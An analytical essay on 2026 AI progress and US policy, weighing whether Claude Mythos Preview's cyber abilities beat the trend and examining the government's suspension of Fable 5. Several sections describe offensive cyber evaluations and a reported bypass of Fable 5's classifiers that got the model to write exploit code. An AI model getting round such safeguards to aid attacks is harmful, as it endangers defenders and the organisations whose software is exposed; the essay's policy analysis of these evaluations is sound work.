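Before either episode, the policy researcher Anton Leicht warned in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared* (August 2024) that progress might plateau because investors lost patience or language models reached a technical limit. Leicht argued that the plateau would probably be temporary, but that policymakers would relax during it and stop trusting people who had predicted rapid progress. Meanwhile, chips would get cheaper and more organisations would build AI into their work, so when a new method arrived, progress and adoption could both be very fast and governments would have little time to respond.

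Leicht was right about the politics, since the appearance of a plateau was enough for Sacks and Krishnan to treat GPT-5 as a refutation of earlier warnings. His account of the technology fits less well. He expected progress to pause for a while during a switch to a new approach, but frontier progress sped up as developers moved to reasoning models. Something like the surge he described did occur, though without a lull beforehand, because developers could add reasoning training to models they already had. DeepSeek did so for about $285,000 in computing. In a later essay, *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht writes that capabilities are growing rapidly and that changes in how developers build models have revived optimism.

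His practical advice holds whether or not progress had stalled. He wanted advocates to hedge their predictions, and governments to spend on expertise, access to models and testing instead of writing narrow rules based on one forecast. A government with a good testing institute could have checked in August 2025 whether GPT-5 was a step back, a pause or a normal release. The advice is less useful to a legislator who has to vote on a particular bill, because a government that has built this capacity still has to decide when to use it.

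In Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy*, Dean Ball, who worked on the AI Action Plan, explains that he opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill on frontier models, because models were not yet good enough at reflecting, catching their own mistakes and backtracking to make him fear a catastrophe soon. He said publicly that he would change his position if they became good enough. After using o1 for several weeks, he decided that they had, and a year later he supported a later bill, SB 53. Other people might choose a different trigger, and Ball judged for himself whether o1 had met his. But because he had named a specific ability in advance, a disappointing Orion or an unpopular GPT-5 would not have been a reason to return to his earlier position.

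## Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and whether it was a jump

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it considered too good at attacking software to release to the public. Analysts have since put its cyber abilities between less than one month and about seven months ahead of the trend. Much of the disagreement arises because they looked at different versions of the model, used different tests, and compared it with different earlier models.

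### What Anthropic claimed and what outsiders could check

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and had turned many flaws into working attacks with little human guidance. Because criminals could have used the model for such attacks, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in important software. It committed up to $100 million in free use to this programme, called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, and the company rated the overall risk of catastrophe from the model as low.

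Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to everyone. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that this probably influenced the decision, and notes that a few days earlier the company had stopped subscribers from using Claude through some third-party tools. The evidence is circumstantial, and both reasons could have played a part.

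On CyberGym, a test built from 1,507 past flaws in real software, Mythos scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Mythos also solved every problem that Anthropic gave it from an older test, Cybench, so that test could not measure how much better it was. In a third test, models had to build working attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser with some of its protections removed. Mythos did far better than Opus 4.6, and it still did better after Anthropic removed the two flaws that nearly all its successes had used. Overall, Mythos could exploit four different flaws, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

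METR, Epoch AI and some government organisations tested Mythos before the announcement, but most outsiders could not use it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, noted that Anthropic had not published a false-positive rate for its cyber tests or compared Mythos with ordinary code-scanning software. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, said he was taking Anthropic's word. He reasoned that the company had shown enough examples, and that a false claim involving so many large firms would quickly backfire. This is a good reason to believe the flaws were real, but a weaker one to believe Mythos was far above the trend, because a partner firm can confirm a flaw without knowing whether an older model would have found it.

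### UK AISI's simulated attacks

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gave outsiders test results that Anthropic had not produced. On the institute's hardest single-skill tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished.

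Mythos was the first model to finish all 32 steps of the attack, which makes it sound like a bigger leap than its average result does. *How good is Mythos?*, a post in the newsletter Point Estimate, points out that Opus 4.6 had completed 28 steps in its best attempt. Counting only finished attacks can make steady progress look sudden, as exact-match scores did for some language model abilities. If all 32 steps must succeed, raising the success rate on each from 90% to 98% raises the chance of finishing from 3% to 52%.

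In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a newer version of Mythos, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released a few weeks after the Mythos announcement, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts is a small sample. On The Last Ones, the newer version of Mythos would do better by at least this much about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally good. On Cooling Tower, the figure would be about 11%, assuming the older version also had ten attempts and failed them all. Neither result means much alone, but together they are fairly good evidence that the newer version was stronger.

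Neither simulation had people defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but said it could not be sure about well-defended ones.

### UK AISI's trend lines

UK AISI also tracks a cyber version of the time horizon, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, based on models released since late 2024. Mythos and GPT-5.5 were both well above the trend lines from these two estimates.

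This is the clearest evidence that Mythos was a jump in the sense of beating a stated trend, because the institute had calculated both lines before it saw the result. The institute kept the February estimate internal at first, so outsiders could not have checked Mythos against it on the day. The line also doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each earlier model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

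The institute could not measure how far above the line Mythos was. Only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos passed all six on every attempt, so the data do not show where it would start to fail. Mythos did this with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of what models could use in the network simulations. Without the limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate a horizon. It said it was too early to tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

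Even if Mythos's horizon were known exactly, its lead in months would depend on the trend line, just as DeepSeek's lag depended on how fast the leaders were improving. A result twice as high as predicted is ahead by one doubling time, which is 4.7 months on the institute's February line and 8 months on its November line. The November line also predicts a lower value for April, so the same result looks even further ahead. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a separate study by Lyptus Research, which timed ten security professionals and did not include Mythos. The study found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. Analysts who think cyber progress had already sped up in 2024 should therefore find Mythos less surprising than those who use the longer history.

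### Why two cyber estimates disagree

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of the linear trend for the best models since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

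*How good is Mythos?* came out about a month earlier and found almost no lead. It fits a separate line to the best earlier scores on each cyber benchmark, calculates how many months ahead Mythos was on each, and takes the median. The result is 0.75 months, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. The same method puts GPT-5.5 slightly further ahead, at 1.36 months.

The two analyses partly covered different models. Microsoft's test and the first UK AISI results used an early version of Mythos. Epoch AI also finds that version very close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received was much stronger, but its results on the network simulations came out too late for the earlier analysis.

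The earlier post and Epoch also used different tests. The earlier post treats CyberGym as its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos scored 83.1% on it, almost exactly what the trend predicted. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch considers CyberGym close to saturated. It estimates that about 5% of the tasks are described too vaguely to solve, and suspects that other problems with the instructions lower the highest fair score further. Much of Mythos's lead in Epoch's own index comes from ExploitBench and ExploitGym, two newer benchmarks on which models still had room to improve.

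Using the median made a large lead harder to detect. Suppose a model is 0, 0, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead on five benchmarks. The median lead is 1 month and the mean is 3.8. The median is the safer summary if the two large leads came from training on similar problems, but it hides most of the improvement if the three small leads came from nearly saturated tests. Epoch gives evidence for the second explanation, so its estimate is probably more accurate for the version that partners used. However, its data would also fit a lead of 3 or 4 months, and several of the scores in its index come from AI companies' own tests.

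The date assigned to Mythos matters too. *How good is Mythos?* objects that its trend lines use the general release date for other models but the announcement date for Mythos. An unreleased model doesn't belong yet on a line meant to show when the public gets an ability. If the line is meant to show when the ability exists, the announcement date is too late, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February. A security agency should care more about when the ability exists, since a foreign laboratory might have a similar model that it has not announced.

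The comparison with GPT-5.5 also changes at equal cost. According to the same post, Mythos cost four to five times as much per token, so an attacker with a fixed budget might have got more out of GPT-5.5 even where Mythos was better at an equal number of tokens.

### Finding flaws and building attacks

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build something that exploits it. Anthropic claimed a leap in both, but the public evidence is much stronger for building exploits.

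R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* reports that, with safeguards off, Mythos built a full working attack for 70.8% of targets in Anthropic's Firefox test. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released later, managed 8.8%. Mythos had a smaller lead over another company's model, GPT-5.5, on ExploitGym, which tests models on 898 real flaws. Mythos succeeded with 157 and GPT-5.5 with 120. The benchmark's creators think only 60–70% of the flaws allow the required kind of attack, which would put the success rates on those flaws at about 27% and 21%. GPT-5.5 succeeded with more flaws in the core of an operating system, 22 to Mythos's 12. If successes by an unintended route also count, Mythos's total is 226 and GPT-5.5's is 210. Each model used its own company's harness, which may account for some of the difference.

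Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough, so it looked at how many serious flaws were recorded at 21 notable organisations. The number was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The timing suggests that Mythos could explain the rise, but Glasswing was also paying for a great deal of searching at the same time. An older model might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running it.

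Users' accounts vary. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that models including Mythos had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks, but that figure does not show how much Mythos contributed. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, was probably among the programs where Mythos had least left to find, because people and AI scanners had already checked it heavily. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and reported four others that turned out not to be real. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the tools he already had. AISLE, a start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic publicised. If AISLE showed them only the relevant code, that was a much easier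 task than searching a whole program.

Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. These advantages could still matter a lot. If checking a report takes two hours, a team spends ten hours per confirmed flaw when one report in five is real, and two and a half hours when four in five are. In the second case, the team could confirm four times as many flaws in the same time, even if the model were no better at noticing them.

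Someone could settle whether Mythos was a jump by giving it and Opus 4.6 the same unexamined programs and the same budget, then having security staff count the real flaws in each report without knowing which model wrote it. The Glasswing partners had the access to run this test, but their published accounts mostly describe what Mythos found.

### One company's trend or the whole field's

Anthropic also claimed that Mythos was above trend in general ability, which it measured with its own version of Epoch's capabilities index. It fitted two straight lines to its best models' scores and found that the later line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on which model it chose as the breakpoint between them. Most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own private ones, and few were hard enough to measure Mythos well, so the error bars were large.

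*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures, shows how much the estimated speedup depends on where the trend is assumed to change. If it changes at Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, progress goes from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. If it changes at Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, progress goes from 15.7 to 67.4, because the rise to Mythos's score then takes place over only two months. The figure in the title comes from multiplying those two months by the ratio of 67.4 to 15.7. Reading the scores directly off Anthropic's chart gives a gain of about 8 points, or six months of progress at the old rate.

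Claude Opus 4.7 followed nine days after Mythos, and its score fit the earlier trend. Anthropic later published scores of 154.1 for Opus 4.7 and 158.3 for Mythos, according to R&D World. That 4.2-point gap equals about three months of progress at the earlier rate, half of what the original chart suggested, but Anthropic calculated the later scores from a small subset of data.

These comparisons include only Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, describes an analysis by Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's public scale and added other companies' models. On that chart, Mythos broke Anthropic's trend but not the field's, since earlier Claude models had been well below OpenAI's and Mythos was narrowly ahead. Some of Anthropic's scores, which R&D World collected from the system card, show the same pattern:

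| Test | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 75.0% |
| SWE-bench Pro (software problems) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% |

In mathematics, Mythos scored 55 points higher than Anthropic's previous best model but only 2 points higher than OpenAI's. On SWE-bench Pro it scored 20 points higher than both, so catching up with OpenAI cannot explain all of the improvement.

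Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether Naam's analysis was meaningful, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that one older model's score on Naam's chart doesn't match the public figure. But *How good is Mythos?* used Epoch's published code and got a result similar to Naam's. It estimates that Mythos is about 1 month ahead of the whole field in general ability, with a range from 1 month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a faulty software benchmark and adding several other benchmarks raises the estimate to 2 months.

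Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should compare Claude models with one another. Earlier Claude models did worse on Epoch's index than their other results suggested, presumably because of weaknesses that Mythos shares. If Mythos did well despite them, later Claude models should too. That is a fair argument about what to expect from Anthropic, but a minister who wants to know how much the best available AI has improved should use the trend across the whole field.

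### Size and breadth

Former White House adviser Dean Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, called Mythos "right about on trend" for its size and the computing power used to train it. He gave no figures, and this is a different kind of trend from the others, because a model can be as good as its size predicts and still arrive earlier than expected if its developer has learned to train a larger one. Mowshowitz accepts that size and the passage of time explain Mythos, but regards the ability to use that size as effectively a break in the trend.

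Anthropic has not published Mythos's training compute. Greenblatt guessed about 10^27 operations, which *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* says is roughly in line with the industry's long-run growth in compute. If that guess is right, Mythos was unusually large for Anthropic but not for its date, which fits the finding that it was well above Anthropic's own trend and only slightly above the field's.

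Ball thought governments could not ignore a model just because it was on trend. He wrote that Mythos made a purely hands-off policy unlikely to work, and proposed transparency rules, government testing for national-security risks and private auditors. The danger to a bank with unpatched software does not depend on when forecasters expected the model.

The critic Gary Marcus disputed that the advance was broad. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he says Mythos is "tuned to particular things" and not even better at biology than its predecessor. The scores partly support him. GPT-5.5 was about level with Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. On BrowseComp, which tests web research, a more expensive version of GPT-5.5 scored 90.1%, compared with 86.9% for Mythos. But Mythos also led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions across many subjects, where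 it was about a month ahead of trend. Tuning for cyber work alone would not easily explain that result.

Mythos's most impressive lead over the trend is also its least reliable. It scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which *How good is Mythos?* puts ten months ahead of trend. However, OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Mythos must have passed more than 50 of those 82 to get that score, which suggests that it had seen some of the answers in training. Anthropic used an AI judge to estimate memorisation and concluded that it was not the main reason for the improvement, but the same judge found more signs of memorisation on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommends instead. Without the SWE-bench Verified result, Mythos was about three months ahead of trend in software.

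### What later models showed

If a model released in April is seven months ahead of a steady trend, the trend will reach that model's level in November. Analysts therefore need to look at models from late 2026, as well as Mythos, to tell whether progress has sped up permanently.

Mythos Preview's first few successors were not much better. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5, released in June, as modestly stronger on cyber benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, says only that the model matched or exceeded Mythos 5 on the company's cyber tests. One would expect such small improvements over five months if Mythos Preview had been an isolated leap and the trend was catching up with it.

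Results from OpenAI's next models suggest the opposite. On 1 December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder simulation, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, never solved it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* says that the simulation took five months to build and that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours. It quotes the institute as saying it saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow down.

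These results make it unlikely that cyber progress stalled after Mythos, but they don't establish a new rate. Even at the February doubling time of 4.7 months, the cyber time horizon would have more than doubled between April and early September, when OpenAI began releasing Astra. Zero Energy is also a test of whether a model finishes, so a moderate improvement at each stage could explain the change from never finishing to finishing every time. The institute has not published a Zero Energy result for Mythos Preview. Testing that model would show how much of the advance came after April, and the institute says it expects to test other companies' models.

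The speed-up in general ability seems to have lasted at Anthropic but not across the field, judging by METR's autumn assessment of the company and Epoch's index for the whole frontier. Anthropic says the gains behind Mythos came from research by humans, not AI, but admits that it can't publish the supporting details.

Withholding Mythos gave defenders some time, though it is hard to say how much. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 was publicly available and performed at about the level of the early version of Mythos. Sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed, but this is only weak evidence about the stronger version that Anthropic had given to its partners. According to UK AISI, the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks had shrunk to 4–7 months by July, from 6–10 months for those released in the first nine months of 2025. If the shorter lag applied to Mythos Preview, a comparable open-weight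 model would be available between August and November 2026. Mowshowitz had guessed that this would take one to two years.

The danger from such a model depends on how well its targets are defended, which the simulations still mostly leave out. Zero Energy had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

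## US government decisions after Mythos, April to November 2026

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the leaders of large American banks to discuss the threat. The meeting took little effort and was a sensible precaution whether or not Mythos was ahead of the trend. By the end of June the government had gone much further. It had ordered a classified test for powerful models, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. It has published very little of the evidence behind these decisions.

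### The cancelled draft and the signed order

Officials had been considering pre-release tests of AI models since at least the spring. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions an early, unsigned draft that would have made the tests mandatory. President Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) links the delay to reported calls from David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, and from technology executives.

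Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, although headlines called it scaled back. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the signed order cuts the government's early access to a model from up to 90 days to 30, when some industry officials wanted 14, and it adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (Washington Technology, 2026) notes that the secretary is to act through the director of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI.

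The shorter review period may help defenders. UK AISI estimated in July that defenders have only four to seven months before open-weight models catch up on cyber tasks. If a developer withholds a model from its partners until the government's review ends, a 90-day review takes up three of those months before companies can start repairing their software, compared with one month for a 30-day review.

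### How a model becomes "covered"

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, which protects civilian federal networks, 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. They also had to choose the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

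The rest of the procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps choose. The order provides no penalty for refusing, and it states that nothing in the section describing this procedure authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

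Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the partners, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners on 7 April, so under the order the government's access could have begun on about 8 March, 12 days after Anthropic's own staff started using an early version.

Much of the order concerns defence. It creates a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures would be useful even if the government never settled on a good threshold.

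### A secret threshold or a public one

Unlike the compute thresholds of 2023, the NSA's benchmark measures cyber ability directly, but it is secret, and testers can apply it only once a model exists. It also doesn't measure other dangers, so a model that was good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

Keeping the test questions secret prevents developers from training on them. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that a public test could also help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. She still opposes the arrangement because the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Researchers and journalists therefore cannot check how the NSA set the threshold or whether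 it treats companies alike.

Such details can decide the result. Suppose the rule covers any model that completes a simulated attack in at least 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a true success rate of 20% would reach the threshold by luck in about 32% of tests, and one with a true rate of 40% would miss it in about 17%. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 30 successes, each error would happen in only 1% or 2% of tests. A developer would want to know which rule applied to its model, and revealing the rule would not help anyone cheat.

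The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends publishing the criteria and classifying only some technical details. This seems right, and CAISI set a partial precedent by publishing the scores from its PortBench test while keeping the questions private.

### Fable 5 from release to return

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, but it has much stronger safeguards. These include *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous.

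| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raises concerns with officials about Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
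| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, reports that Jassy was answering the administration's request for feedback. The next day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials in three calls that they had misunderstood the problem. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, and quotes one of them calling export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

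*The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) identifies Jassy's phone call as the trigger. But two officials told the Washington Post that the administration had begun considering controls weeks earlier, in a dispute over who had access to Mythos. According to the story, which also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust — and then its flagship product*, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that about 50 more had access. One of the 50 was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account, saying the company had not withheld any partner's name and had first heard a threat of export controls on 12 June.

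The order of 12 June was an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use the models, as the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains. The episode never appeared in the Federal Register. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut out Americans as well.

Export controls were a poor fit for the problem because the letter did not cover American criminals, who could use a way round the safeguards just as well. The Atlantic Council adds that such controls normally restrict particular uses, such as building a weapon, rather than cutting off a whole class of users from a service. The controls also alarmed allies. At the G7 summit that month, President Emmanuel Macron of France warned in front of Trump that American companies would be hurt too if the US could switch off AI overnight.

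The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the controls a stark contradiction of the executive order. They certainly went against its spirit, but the legal case for a contradiction is weaker. The ban on licensing covers only what its own section of the order authorizes. Another section leaves agencies' existing powers intact, and the Commerce Department reportedly relied on export-control law already in force.

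### What each side knew

Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. When they used it, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. Officials may also have had classified information, but nothing public shows that they did.

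Anthropic called the finding narrow. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Its first statement did not mention the exploit code, which it first discussed on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By then it had tested eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also argued in an open letter that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous.

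These comparisons weaken the argument that Amazon's examples showed Fable 5 to be more dangerous than its rivals, but they don't show whether the same bypass would have worked for harder tasks. A task that eight other models can do cannot show whether an attacker has reached the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. A better test would have combined the bypass with problems that Mythos 5 could solve and older models could not. Anthropic says the bypass exposed none of Mythos 5's distinctive abilities, but does not describe a test of this kind.

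Finding a narrow bypass was only weak evidence that the safeguards were bad, because testers find narrow bypasses for almost every model. Suppose they find one within days for 95% of models with weak safeguards and 80% of models with strong ones. An official who had put the chance of weak safeguards at 50% should then raise it to about 54%. A *universal* bypass, which opens up a wide range of harmful abilities, would have been much stronger evidence. Anthropic said that nobody had found one, although government testers, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch.

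So part of the government had helped to test Fable 5 before another part shut it down. NDTV names the Treasury Secretary, the White House cyber director and the head of export controls among the officials in the discussions, but nobody from CAISI. The officials could have asked CAISI to repeat Anthropic's comparison over a few days. Because Fable 5 ran on Anthropic's servers and was not an open-weight model, the government could still have ordered a shutdown afterwards. Waiting would have been a mistake only if serious attacks were likely in those few days, and nobody has published evidence that they were.

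Anthropic had an obvious interest in a mild interpretation, but in April it had publicly said that Mythos was too dangerous to release. The security expert Alex Stamos told Tech Policy Press that the company had partly created its own problem by exaggerating the model's capabilities. He still thought Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs and very good at writing working exploits. Officials who believed Anthropic's April claims had some reason to worry when someone got past the safeguards on a model with the same core.

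### Why the government lifted the controls

Anthropic's main argument, that weaker models could find the same flaws, was available on 12 June, but the government still acted. An official told the Washington Post that, before lifting the controls, the administration wanted stronger protection against bypasses and a full account of who had received Mythos.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says anything that gets through is too vague to help an attacker, and it monitors use for signs of an attack. The new classifier also blocks more programming requests that are harmless.

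According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, CAISI's assessment supports lifting the controls, but it also casts doubt on the decision to impose them, because the old safeguards were the ones in place on 12 June.

In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved US organisations. Most of these terms concern the company's conduct, which suggests that the government wanted more control over future releases as well as a fix for this one. It has not explained how much weight it gave to each.

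The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what available tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first criterion, since it added little to what available tools can do. Anthropic may well be right, but a company should not be the only judge of bypasses in its own product.

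The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before the government suspends a public model. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the suspension order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. This requirement would probably have prevented the Fable 5 order, since nobody has reported harm from the bypass. It might also prevent a justified order, because officials with strong evidence of an imminent attack would have to wait for the damage to begin. A better standard would be a finding that a bypass gives attackers an important ability they cannot get elsewhere, which CAISI could test for in advance.

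### GPT-5.6 and "de facto licensing"

On 26 June, while the controls on Fable 5 were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. It had planned to release the model to everyone, but the government asked it to start with a limited preview. OpenAI shared the partners' names with officials. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that the government made the request because it was concerned about the model's cyber abilities, as it had been with Fable 5. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch.

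Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, and concluded from OpenAI's delay that it was not. The question was reasonable because the Pentagon had named Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, a label it usually applies to foreign adversaries, and the two sides were still in court. The request to OpenAI makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic fully explains the government's actions. It doesn't rule out unequal treatment, since OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after its launch.

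The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat, and that a programme is not voluntary if companies expect punishment for refusing. OpenAI complied two weeks after Anthropic's suspension, which fits this account, but it might have agreed anyway to protect its relations with the government. The company said such a process should not become the long-term default.

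Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum share part of this concern. Tom's Hardware quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute as warning that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could let it punish companies it dislikes. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It objects that there are no public rules, independent review or limits on how that power could be used.

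What happened to GPT-5.6 can fairly be called "de facto licensing", even though OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. The arrangement was worse for developers than a formal licence in one respect, because a licence would normally come with published criteria and a right of appeal. Even Biden's 2023 order, which Trump had revoked as an obstacle to innovation, did not let officials decide when a developer could release a model.

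### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and a White House official confirmed this two days later without describing its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Trump's order had told the agencies to design it with AI developers. Yet Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans as saying that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the day the White House was due to brief them. The framework was expected to resemble tests already under way, so the companies probably knew roughly what it would contain. A smaller developer without an invitation would have had to decide whether to take part without being able to read the framework.

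In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anything. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say whether a company took part. Several senators and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, have asked the White House for information. The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, two weeks after six technology companies signed a separate voluntary accord there.

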